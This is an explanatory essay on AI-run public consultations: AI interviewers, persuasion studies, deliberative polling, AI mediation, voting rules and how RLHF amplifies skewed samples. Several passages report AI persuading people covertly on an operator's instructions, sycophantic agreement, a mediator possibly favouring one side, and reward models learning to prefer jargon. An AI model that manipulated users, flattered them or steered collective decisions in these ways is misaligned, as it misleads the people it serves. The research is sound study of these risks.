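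In *Can AI interview?*, a larger comparison, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either a trained human interviewer or a small language model about times they had needed help with their studies. The interviews took about as long in both groups, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text from each person. Coders found no difference in how specific the answers were, but the study was too small to rule out a gap of up to three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Only students talking to the AI skipped questions. On the first day, the AI repeated itself and in one interview produced long irrelevant passages, so the researchers discarded its four interviews from that day and revised the system.

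These results suggest that an AI can keep people talking and on topic. They don't show whether people give an AI the same answers they would give a person, or whether those answers are closer to what they want. Testing that would require randomly assigning people to an AI or a human interviewer and comparing how many in each group favour a policy.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 67,056 job applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them. The AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention. Human recruiters still made the hiring decisions, so the AI interviews must have given them useful information. But employers can see whether a new employee stays, while a consultation about values has no comparable check.

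An AI interviewer may have an advantage over a human one on sensitive subjects. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of research on AI voice interviewers, suggests using them for topics such as money and sexuality, where people may give a human interviewer the answer that makes them look good. But it recommends them mainly for studies in which follow-up questions aren't crucial. That seriously limits the interview proposal, because a two-hour conversation about someone's values consists largely of follow-up questions.

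The AI's behaviour can also change from one version to the next. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) used an AI to interview 571 people in Germany about migration, and told it to remain neutral and not steer anyone. When the researchers tried the newly released GPT-5 before the study, it lost focus and asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews became far too long. They went back to GPT-4o, the model they had written the instructions for. If a company updated its model halfway through a consultation, it could mistake the effects of the update for a change in public opinion.

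Language could create false differences between countries in the same way. Both comparisons with human interviewers were in English, but Anthropic's interviews were in 70 languages. Suppose the AI speaks group B's language poorly and records one in five of its members' answers as the opposite of what they meant. Measured support in B would be 44% instead of 40%, because B has more opponents than supporters. Overall support would appear to be 49% instead of 46%, and the two groups would seem more alike than they are.

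### How far an AI can move people

An interviewer that set out to change people's minds could have a far larger effect. In June 2026, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The revised version covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants.

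In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. In the first experiment, the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political instead. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved people's ratings than the control conversation did.

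| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Received the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching | More research, and practice against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

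None of the 275 people who tried to persuade participants in the first two experiments was clearly better at it than the AI. In another experiment, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to human message length and reply speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell when a claim was false.

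Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. If an AI interviewer argued for the policy in the two-group world and persuaded opponents at the same rate, measured support would rise from 46% to 72%. If it argued against the policy and persuaded supporters at that rate, support would fall to 24%. Even a perfect random sample would give either result, depending on which side the AI took. These figures somewhat overstate the AI's influence, because some people change their answer without hearing any argument.

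Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers could contact again. A government or company that acted on such a consultation a year later might be following opinions the participants no longer held.

An AI interviewer may change people's preferences much less if it isn't told to persuade them. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, randomly assigned American voters to discuss a policy issue with a language model. Models told to argue for one side shifted people's views by more than 10 points compared with models without such instructions. Conversations with the uninstructed models had no detectable effect, and the experiment was precise enough to rule out the smallest shift the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful.

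Persuasion depends largely on what the operator tells the model to do, and participants may not notice those instructions. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people who talked to a politically biased model moved towards its position, sometimes against their own party's usual position. Only about 6% of participants had asked the model for its opinion. Warnings help a little. In an experiment reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), telling people that a model was politically biased reduced its persuasive effect by 23–28%.

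*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares ordinary AI chats with chats in which the model was more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ordinary chats appear to have brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, while the more sycophantic chats had no clear effect. An agreeable interviewer might therefore leave opinions roughly where they were, which is what a survey needs. But it would also leave people's mistakes uncorrected, and it might praise a hasty answer that a more critical interviewer would have asked them to reconsider.

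### When a change of mind is an improvement

Someone who has never thought about a policy may give a better account of what they want after learning what it costs and hearing from people it would affect, so a change from their first answer isn't necessarily an error. Deliberation is structured discussion in which people get information and hear opposing arguments before they give their answer.

The political scientist James Fishkin designed Deliberative Polling to measure how informed discussion affects people's opinions. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, then invite the respondents to spend a weekend discussing the issues. Participants receive briefing materials that advocates of competing positions have checked for balance. They talk in small groups with trained moderators, agree on questions and put them to experts who disagree with each other. At the end, each participant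 privately answers the original survey again. The groups don't have to reach agreement, which reduces the pressure to go along with the majority.

In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues ran an experiment called America in One Room. More than 500 registered voters from across the United States met in Texas for a long weekend to discuss five issues, including immigration, health care and the economy. A control group of more than 800 people answered the same surveys without attending. Comparing the two groups let the researchers separate the effect of the weekend from the effects of the news and of answering the same questions twice.

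Participants' opinions changed far more than those of the control group. Support among Republicans for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from about 79% to 40%. Support among Democrats for a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour fell from about 83% to 59%. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the issues that had divided the parties. A year later, the participants still voted differently from the control group.

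These shifts are larger than those in the AI persuasion experiments, so we can't judge whether a change is an improvement by its size. The case for deliberation depends on how the change came about. The participants heard both sides, could question the experts and had time to think. The control group shows that the weekend changed people's minds, but not whether the information, the discussion or the friendly company was responsible.

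Fishkin's method also makes the sample less informative than its size suggests, because participants who talk to each other influence each other's answers. Suppose 500 people meet in groups of 12, and after the discussion, answers within the same group have a correlation of 0.1. The sample is then only as informative as about 240 people who deliberated independently.

An AI could make this kind of discussion available to far more people by presenting the best arguments on each side and answering questions. But in a Deliberative Poll, rival advocates check the materials and rival experts answer the questions. If one model writes both sides, participants have no independent way to find out whether it has made one side look weaker than it is.

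AI can also help people discuss politics without changing their positions. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in some divisive online conversations an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase their messages. Their partners rated these conversations more highly, and both people became more willing to let opponents express their views, but their policy positions stayed the same.

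### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator that helps small groups to find common ground. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher known for his work on how people reach understanding through discussion. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Each member of the group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
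2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. Another model uses each member's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the winner, or the top few drafts for the members to rank themselves.
5. The members write criticisms of the winning statement, and the system uses them to produce revised drafts and hold another election.

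One question takes about 15 minutes, and the members communicate only through the system. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports the original experiments on 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a little over 56% chose the AI's statements, where 50% would mean no preference.

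The groups were also less divided afterwards, whereas groups that only read each other's opinions were not. So the AI's statements, or the work of criticising them, reduced the division. In a sample that matched the British population on demographic traits, separate groups moved in the same direction on some topics. This could be because one side had better arguments or because the mediator consistently favoured one side. Researchers could test this by giving the same opinions to several AI models and to human mediators, then comparing the groups' final views.

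An AI should also be careful about treating a group's statement as a measurement of its members' opinions. The original researchers found that the first statements weighted majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, but that the revised ones gave minorities more than their share. This may be a good way to write something that everyone can accept. But in a group of five from the two-group world, with one member from A and four from B, the member from A could have much more than a fifth of the influence.

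Critics also question whether agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* recounts Volpe's 2025 argument that Habermas himself never wanted to steer discussions towards consensus. A system that rewards widely acceptable statements may leave out a disagreement that participants would have wanted recorded. Also in 2025, Palomo Hernández argued that the choices of training data, goal and voting rule each build in a particular idea of what deliberation is for.

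*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a later study in which people, especially those already sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it. An AI mediator might therefore improve the discussion but make the participants less representative.

### Can people who have deliberated speak for everyone else?

Suppose an AI draws a perfect random sample from the two-group world and organises an excellent deliberation. Support falls from 70% to 60% among the participants from A, who learn that the policy will cost others more than they had realised. Among those from B, it rises from 40% to 55% because they learn of benefits they hadn't known about:

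- before deliberating: 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46
- after deliberating: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.56

The participants matched the public when they arrived, but they no longer do. The final result of 56% is 10 points too high as a measure of what people think today, though it might be exactly right as an estimate of what they would think after deliberating. Extrapolated preferences take the same idea much further, to what people would want after becoming wiser in ways that nobody can observe, whereas the AI can observe real people changing their minds as they deliberate.

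The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving such a group political authority. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that random selection makes the participants resemble the public only until they start deliberating. As deliberation improves their opinions, those opinions become less like everyone else's. People who weren't there haven't heard the arguments and can't hold the participants to account, yet a binding decision would require them to defer blindly to the group. In the two-group world, the AI would adopt a policy that 54% of the public opposes, on the ground that they would support it if they knew more. Lafont still thinks these groups can usefully draw attention to issues or challenge a decision, as long as the wider public then debates the matter itself.

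Fishkin answers that a deliberating sample represents what the public would think under good conditions. Its members arrived as ordinary citizens, and the lottery could have chosen anyone. Their conclusions therefore give others a reason to reconsider. Ordinary polls often can't do this because many respondents have barely thought about the question. He generally presents the results as advice to voters and officials, and wants many more people to deliberate so that the gap between participants and the public shrinks.

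His reply is stronger when the group advises than when it decides. A voter who reads that support rose to 56% can look at the reasons and remain opposed, but an AI that acts on the 56% takes that choice away. The prediction might also be wrong, since another random sample with different moderators could reach a different conclusion. Organisers can check this by running several separate deliberations. They can also publish the arguments and survey people who didn't take part, to see whether the wider public is persuaded. If most of those surveyed still oppose the policy after hearing the case for it, the participants' conclusions don't generalise to the wider public.

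## What happens to the bias when answers are combined and a model is trained on them?

A developer has to combine people's answers into one collective preference, and will usually train a model on the result. Some rules for combining answers are much more sensitive to a skewed sample than others. The usual way of training a chatbot can also make the error larger. In the two-group world, it can raise the consultation's error from 18 points to 64.

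### One set of answers, three results

Suppose people in the two-group world can also choose a limited version of the policy, and they rate all three options from 0 to 10. To keep things simple, all supporters give the same ratings, and so do all opponents:

| | Supporters (46%) | Opponents (54%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full policy | 10 | 4 | 6.8 |
| Limited version | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| No policy | 0 | 10 | 5.4 |

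Majority vote chooses having no policy, which 54% of people rank first. Averaging the ratings chooses the full policy, because supporters care more about the outcome than opponents do. A third rule chooses the limited version, which nobody ranks first, because its least satisfied group is more satisfied than the least satisfied group under any other option.

In the lopsided consultation, 64% of participants are supporters. Majority vote now chooses the full policy, so the skewed sample reverses the result. Averaging still chooses the full policy, but its lead over no policy triples from 1.4 to 4.2 points. The third rule still chooses the limited version because it does not depend on group size.

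Averaging worked here partly by luck. If opponents rated the full policy 2 instead of 4, it would win by only 0.3 points, and a consultation that reached only group B would reverse the result. Averaging goes most wrong when the sample misses people with a lot at stake. It also rewards exaggeration. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. Someone who thinks an answer deserves a 3, and expects two other people to give it a 6, can report 0 instead and pull the average down from 5 to 4, closer to what they want. The median would stay at 6 whatever they reported, but it ignores how strongly people feel.

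Protecting the worst-off group depends on who defines the groups. If the groups are A and B instead of supporters and opponents, the same rule chooses the full policy, which has an average rating of 8.2 in A and 6.4 in B. The rule also can't protect a group that is missing from the sample, and it can easily go wrong when the sample includes only a few people from each group. Suppose there are 20 groups, all with a true average rating of 5, and ten people from each take part. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 3, the lowest group average will typically be about 3.2, so the AI would try to help a group that looks badly off only by chance.

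### Arrow's theorem

It would be convenient if one rule were clearly the right one. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow showed why this is too much to hope for when people rank three or more options. He looked for a rule that meets these conditions:

- It accepts any rankings people submit and always produces a consistent collective ranking, so if X is above Y and Y is above Z, then X is above Z.
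- If everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two options, whatever they think of Z.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets all of them. In a dictatorship, one person's preferences always decide the collective ranking, whatever anyone else wants. The usual way out is to give up the third condition, but many rules remain, and they disagree. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with 23 voters:

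| Voters | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Z wins with 25 points, ahead of Y with 24 and X with 20. Instant runoff eliminates Z, which has the fewest first places, and X then beats Y by 12 votes to 11. The third method, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so the preferences form a cycle. The method drops the narrowest majority, X over Y, so Y wins.

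A skewed sample can hide this disagreement. If the nine people who rank Y first are only half as likely to take part as everyone else, all three methods choose Z. An organiser who compared the methods on this sample would conclude that the choice of method doesn't matter, even though it decides the winner in the full population.

Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule has everyone's rankings. Qiu proves a similar result for an AI that has only a random sample, where the conditions can hold only with high probability:

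- The AI almost never reverses a preference that everyone shares.
- If two populations split the same way between X and Y, the AI almost always ranks X and Y in the same order for both.
- If a population leans towards X or Y, the AI almost always settles on one order for them, and doesn't waver from one sample to the next.

"Almost" means the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. If each issue has at least three options and the AI may choose any combination of rankings, no method meets all three conditions. Qiu doesn't need a separate condition against dictators because the method treats participants as interchangeable.

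Limits on what the AI may choose can remove the conflict. Qiu imagines a jury ranking acquittal, community service and imprisonment for several defendants. If the jury must not punish a $5,000 burglary more harshly than a $50,000 one, it can always make its ranking for the smaller burglary more lenient, but it can't always make it more severe. For a defendant in an unrelated fraud case, the jury can swap any two outcomes in either direction, so a series of permitted changes can lead back to the original ranking. Qiu shows that one such issue is enough to make the conditions incompatible again, in a slightly stronger form. Many of the questions an AI would face are probably unrelated in this way.

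With only two options, majority vote works, because Arrow's third condition is met automatically when there are no other options to affect the result. For most other questions, a better sample makes the rankings more accurate, but somebody still has to choose the rule for combining them.

### From choices to a trained model

Chatbot developers often choose a rule for combining people's judgments without saying so. Most use some form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to score new answers, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

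The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry formula. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, then

probability that people choose the first = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

The odds of the first answer winning are therefore e^(r₁ − r₂). Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the policy in the two-group world is a good idea. One answer is in favour, the other is against, and each participant chooses the answer they agree with. If the choices reflect the whole population, the odds are 46 to 54 and the favourable answer scores 0.16 lower than the other. In the lopsided consultation, the odds are 64 to 36 and it scores 0.58 higher. So far the error is the same size as before, because the scores are just the sample's proportions in another form.

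The error can grow in the next step. If the developer simply maximised the average score, the chatbot would always give the winning answer, however narrow the win. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that this would happen even with a 51–49 split. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise

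average score − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. A large β keeps the chatbot close to the starting model, and a small β lets it chase high scores. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best solution. Setting the derivative to zero for each answer gives

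log(new probability) = log(old probability) + score/β + constant

For two answers, the constant cancels. Combining this with the Bradley–Terry formula gives

trained odds = starting odds × (sample odds)^(1/β)

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model, is built on the same formula, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

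If the starting model is indifferent, its odds are 1, and only the sample odds matter. With β = 0.2, the exponent is 5:

- trained on the true 46%: (46/54)⁵ = 0.45, so the chatbot gives the favourable answer 31% of the time
- trained on the biased 64%: (64/36)⁵ = 17.8, so it gives the favourable answer 95% of the time

| β | Trained on the true 46% | Trained on the biased 64% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
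| 2 | 48% | 57% | 9 |
| 1 | 46% | 64% | 18 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 76% | 34 |
| 0.2 | 31% | 95% | 64 |
| 0.1 | 17% | 99.7% | 83 |

When β is 1, the chatbot reproduces the sample's proportions. When β is below 1, the chatbot exaggerates them, and when β is above 1, it stays closer to the starting model, which is equally likely to give each answer. We can't judge a developer's training from β alone, because multiplying every score by five has the same effect as dividing β by five. The table assumes that training reaches the best solution, and stopping early leaves the chatbot closer to the starting model.

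### When training enlarges an error

Near an even split, training multiplies small errors by about 1/β, whether they come from selection bias or random sampling. A random sample of 1,000 people from the two-group world, large enough for an opinion poll, would usually find between 43% and 49% support. After training with β = 0.2, the chatbot would give the favourable answer between 20% and 45% of the time.

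Errors can also shrink. If 90% of the population prefer an answer but only 80% of a biased sample do, the chatbot gives that answer more than 99.9% of the time whichever figure its training reflects. The sampling error then has almost no effect, but the chatbot also almost never expresses the view of the other 10%. Whether this is acceptable depends on the request. When people disagree about which of two recipes is clearer, almost always giving the more popular one does little harm. On a political question, the chatbot would present one side's view as if hardly anyone disagreed.

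The starting model matters too. Suppose it already gives the favourable answer 90% of the time, perhaps because most of the text it was trained on was favourable. With β = 0.2, training on the true 46% lowers this only to 80%, so the chatbot usually gives the minority's answer even though the sample was perfect. Xiao and colleagues argue that such starting biases are common. When they generated pairs of answers with two small models, the models often assigned one answer a much higher probability than the other. Some of this difference may reflect length, because a longer text has a lower probability, so it doesn't show an equally strong bias towards one opinion.

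Real models can also concentrate on fewer answers than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes that the model can produce any mix of answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model can't represent the ideal mix and β is small, training tends to push it towards a few high-scoring answers. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction about tasks with right and wrong answers. It seems plausible that the same would happen with divided opinions, but the paper doesn't test this.

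The reward model can add its own errors by learning the wrong pattern from people's choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of the data used to train several open reward models. When only one of two answers was formatted as a list or similar structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. In a separate test with pairs of answers meant to differ only in structure, models preferred the structured one 89.5% of the time.

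These two percentages aren't directly comparable as before and after, because they come from different pairs of answers. On the test pairs, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's only about 15% of the time, so people must have liked the structured answers too. The evidence of a learned bias is stronger for jargon and vagueness, where the choices differed on more than half of the pairs. A consultation could therefore recruit the right people, record their choices correctly and still produce a chatbot that uses more jargon than they want.

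### What the scores mean when people differ

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that all choices come from one set of scores plus some noise. When people want different things, the reward model still has to give each answer a single score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as who made the choice. It shows that if people compare every pair of answers equally often, and there is enough data, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is how often each one beats the others on average.

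A reward model trained on the preferences of the 23 voters above would therefore score Z highest, although 13 of them prefer Y to Z. The developer would have adopted one of the three voting rules without deciding to.

Under the Borda count, adding a near-copy of one answer can change which answer wins. This matters for chatbots, which can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose the developer adds a near-copy of Z, and people choose between the two versions at random. Y now wins 37 of its 69 comparisons, while each version of Z wins 36.5, so Y overtakes Z even though nobody's preferences have changed. Conitzer and colleagues note that near-duplicates are probably common among chatbot answers, and recommend considering whether a rule can cope with them.

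Siththaranjan and colleagues also show how a reward model can overlook people with a lot at stake. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college in the United States, using feedback from its customers, who are mostly well off. The well-off customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Most users save a little time, but poorer students could miss their chance to go to college.

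A representative sample wouldn't necessarily fix this. Suppose 20% of students have low incomes, the information is worth 10 points to each of them, and it costs every other student 1 point. On average, mentioning the grants is worth

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points

But 80% of students still choose the answer without the grants. With β = 0.2 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the trained chatbot would mention the grants about once in a thousand conversations. The customers' high incomes make the problem worse, but most of it comes from asking people which answer they prefer without asking how much the choice matters to them.

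More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't always help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always work out which answer is best on average from such choices alone, even with unlimited data. A method can work in some cases, such as when people's differences are random and equally large for every answer. The information about grants is different, because one identifiable group needs it much more than everyone else does.

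### How far average welfare can fall

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how bad the result can be. Its measure, distortion, is the highest average satisfaction any trained model could have achieved divided by the average satisfaction the actual model achieves. Each person's satisfaction with an answer lies between 0 and 1. People tend to choose the answer they like better, and a number k describes how reliably they do so. With k = 5, someone choosing between answers worth 1 and 0 to them picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

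Even in this favourable setting, if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

which is about 2.5 when k = 5. To see why, imagine that 1% of people value one particular answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values that answer at 0 and all the others at 0.004. The minority almost always choose their answer, while the majority are nearly indifferent and choose against it only slightly more often than for it. These effects cancel, so the answer wins exactly half of its comparisons, like every other answer. Its average value is 0.01, about 2.5 times that of the others, but nothing in the data reveals which answer it is.

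RLHF can do considerably worse. Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, its worst-case distortion grows at least twice as fast as this minimum when k is large. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with k. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, nearly everyone loves the first of three answers and mildly likes the second, while a tiny minority wants only the third. People mostly compare the second and third answers with the first, and both usually lose. But the third loses slightly less often, because the minority reliably choose it, so it scores higher than the second. If the starting model almost never produces the first answer and the penalty stops it from learning to, training favours the third answer over the second, even though hardly anyone wants the third.

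This example works only if people compare a mix of answers very different from the mix the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether RLHF can fail as badly when the two mixes match. But the result suggests that organizers of a consultation need to choose the answers people compare as carefully as they choose the people, because both determine the scores.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that would win at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other mix the model is allowed to produce, instead of giving each answer a score. For the 23 voters, with no penalty, that mix is Y 64% of the time, X 27% and Z, the answer RLHF scores highest, only 9%. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning's distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum, with or without the penalty.

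That is a strong guarantee against the worst case, but it doesn't correct a skewed sample. With only two possible answers and no penalty, Nash learning always gives the answer the majority chose. In the two-group world, a model trained on the lopsided consultation would always answer in favour of the policy, whereas one trained on the whole population would always answer against it.

### Whose views come out?

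Early measurements suggest that trained models express a narrow range of views. Xiao and colleagues cite 2023 work by Santurkar and others, who found that language models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. In 2026, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* found a similar loss of variety.

Stanford HAI's *The Challenge of Aligning AI ChatBots* (2024) describes a study by Michael Ryan, William Held and Diyi Yang of how alignment training changes models. They became interested in the subject after noticing that models handled American English better than Indian or Nigerian English. They tested models on nine languages, three regional varieties of English and the values of seven countries, with questions such as whether divorce is morally acceptable. They concluded that the training unintentionally steers many models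 towards Western tastes and values.

Those models are now old. The 2026 simulations by Jian, Mou and colleagues gave broadly similar results, but they also used older models, and they had the models answer for someone else rather than express their own views.

The people who gave the feedback are not necessarily the cause of such results. The text that English-language models learn from comes largely from English-speaking countries, but the annotators often come from Southeast Asia. Ryan and colleagues suspected that part of the annotation process was biased and left the question to future work.

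The formula for trained odds implies that we can't tell from a chatbot's final answers alone whether its bias came from the consultation. Suppose a chatbot in the two-group world was trained with β = 0.2 and now favours the policy 95% of the time. It might have started out indifferent and learned this preference from the lopsided consultation. Or it might have started out favouring the policy 97.5% of the time, and training on a perfect sample then reduced that slightly to 95%.

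One way to tell these apart is to ask the starting model the same questions before the feedback training. Another is to train two copies of the starting model on feedback from different groups and keep everything else the same, so that any systematic difference between them must come from the feedback. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI applied the same idea to written rules instead of individual choices.

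### Training on divided preferences

To stop training from exaggerating the majority, Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, chosen so that the best solution reproduces the reward model's own proportions. In tests on two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, a version of this method reduced the gap between the chatbots' preferences and the reward models' by 29% and 41%.

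One side effect was that, in one setting, the average answer from Llama-2-7B became nearly twice as long. The method matches the chatbot to the reward model, which may be wrong. In the two-group world, the method would ideally bring the biased chatbot down from 95% to 64%. That would remove the error that training added but leave the 18 points that came from the sample.

Siththaranjan and colleagues changed the reward model to estimate a range of scores for each answer, which distinguishes an answer everyone finds mediocre from one that some people love and others hate. They tested it by combining two sets of choices, one in which people had picked the more helpful answer and one in which they had picked the less harmful one, without telling the model which was which. In one version of their method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned only from the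 choices about helpfulness, and 77% when it learned only from those about harm. With both sets combined, this fell to 53%, a sign that the data contained a disagreement nobody had recorded.

A developer can then avoid answers that would score very badly by somebody's standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this by judging each answer on the bottom 1% of its estimated scores. The ordinary reward model gave the harmful answer the higher score for 25% of requests designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The best version of the new method reduced this to 13%, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68% to 66%. When answers were not judged on their lowest scores, the new reward models favoured the harmful answer for 31% and 32% of these requests, more often than the ordinary model did.

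Judging answers by their lowest scores resembles protecting the worst-off group, and it should likewise depend little on how large each group is in the sample. It has the same weakness, because a group that never took part can't lower an answer's score. The test also involved two standards for judging answers, and disagreements between groups of people may be harder to detect because people differ in many more ways.

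Separate reward models for different groups would deal with a lopsided mix of participants more directly. In the two-group world, one model would estimate support for the policy at 70% in A and the other at 40% in B. The developer could combine these estimates according to each group's share of the population and get 46%, however many participants came from each group. This works like weighting and has the same limits. If the developer trained a chatbot on the combined result with β = 0.2, its answers would still favour the policy only 31% of the time.

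Conitzer and colleagues propose a more detailed version. A model would learn to predict how a person with given traits would rate any answer. The developer would use it to predict the ratings of a representative set of imaginary people, then combine those ratings by an openly stated rule. They also suggest having several people rank the same answers and combining the rankings before training the reward model, or showing the user several representative answers. They report no experiments on these proposals. The main advantage is that people could see which aggregation rule the developer had chosen and argue about it.

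Personalisation reduces the need to combine preferences. Suppose a company trains one chatbot for A and another for B, again with β = 0.2. A's chatbot would favour the policy 99% of the time and B's 12%. People would get an answer they agree with 60% of the time, compared with 52% from a single chatbot trained on the whole population and 46% from one trained on the lopsided consultation. But training would exaggerate the majority view within each group, so the 30% of A who oppose the policy would hardly ever see their view. A chatbot that adapted to each person would avoid this, though agreeing with the user is a poor goal when the question has a factual answer.

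Conitzer and colleagues compare having several AI systems to friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up for dinner. They warn that this may divide people unnecessarily, and that AI systems with different goals could come into conflict. It also works only when different people can have different outcomes. A chatbot can be blunt with one user and gentle with another, but a government that adopts a single system can't give each citizen a different one. The policy in the two-group world is also a shared decision, so A and B will both have to live with whatever the AI chooses.
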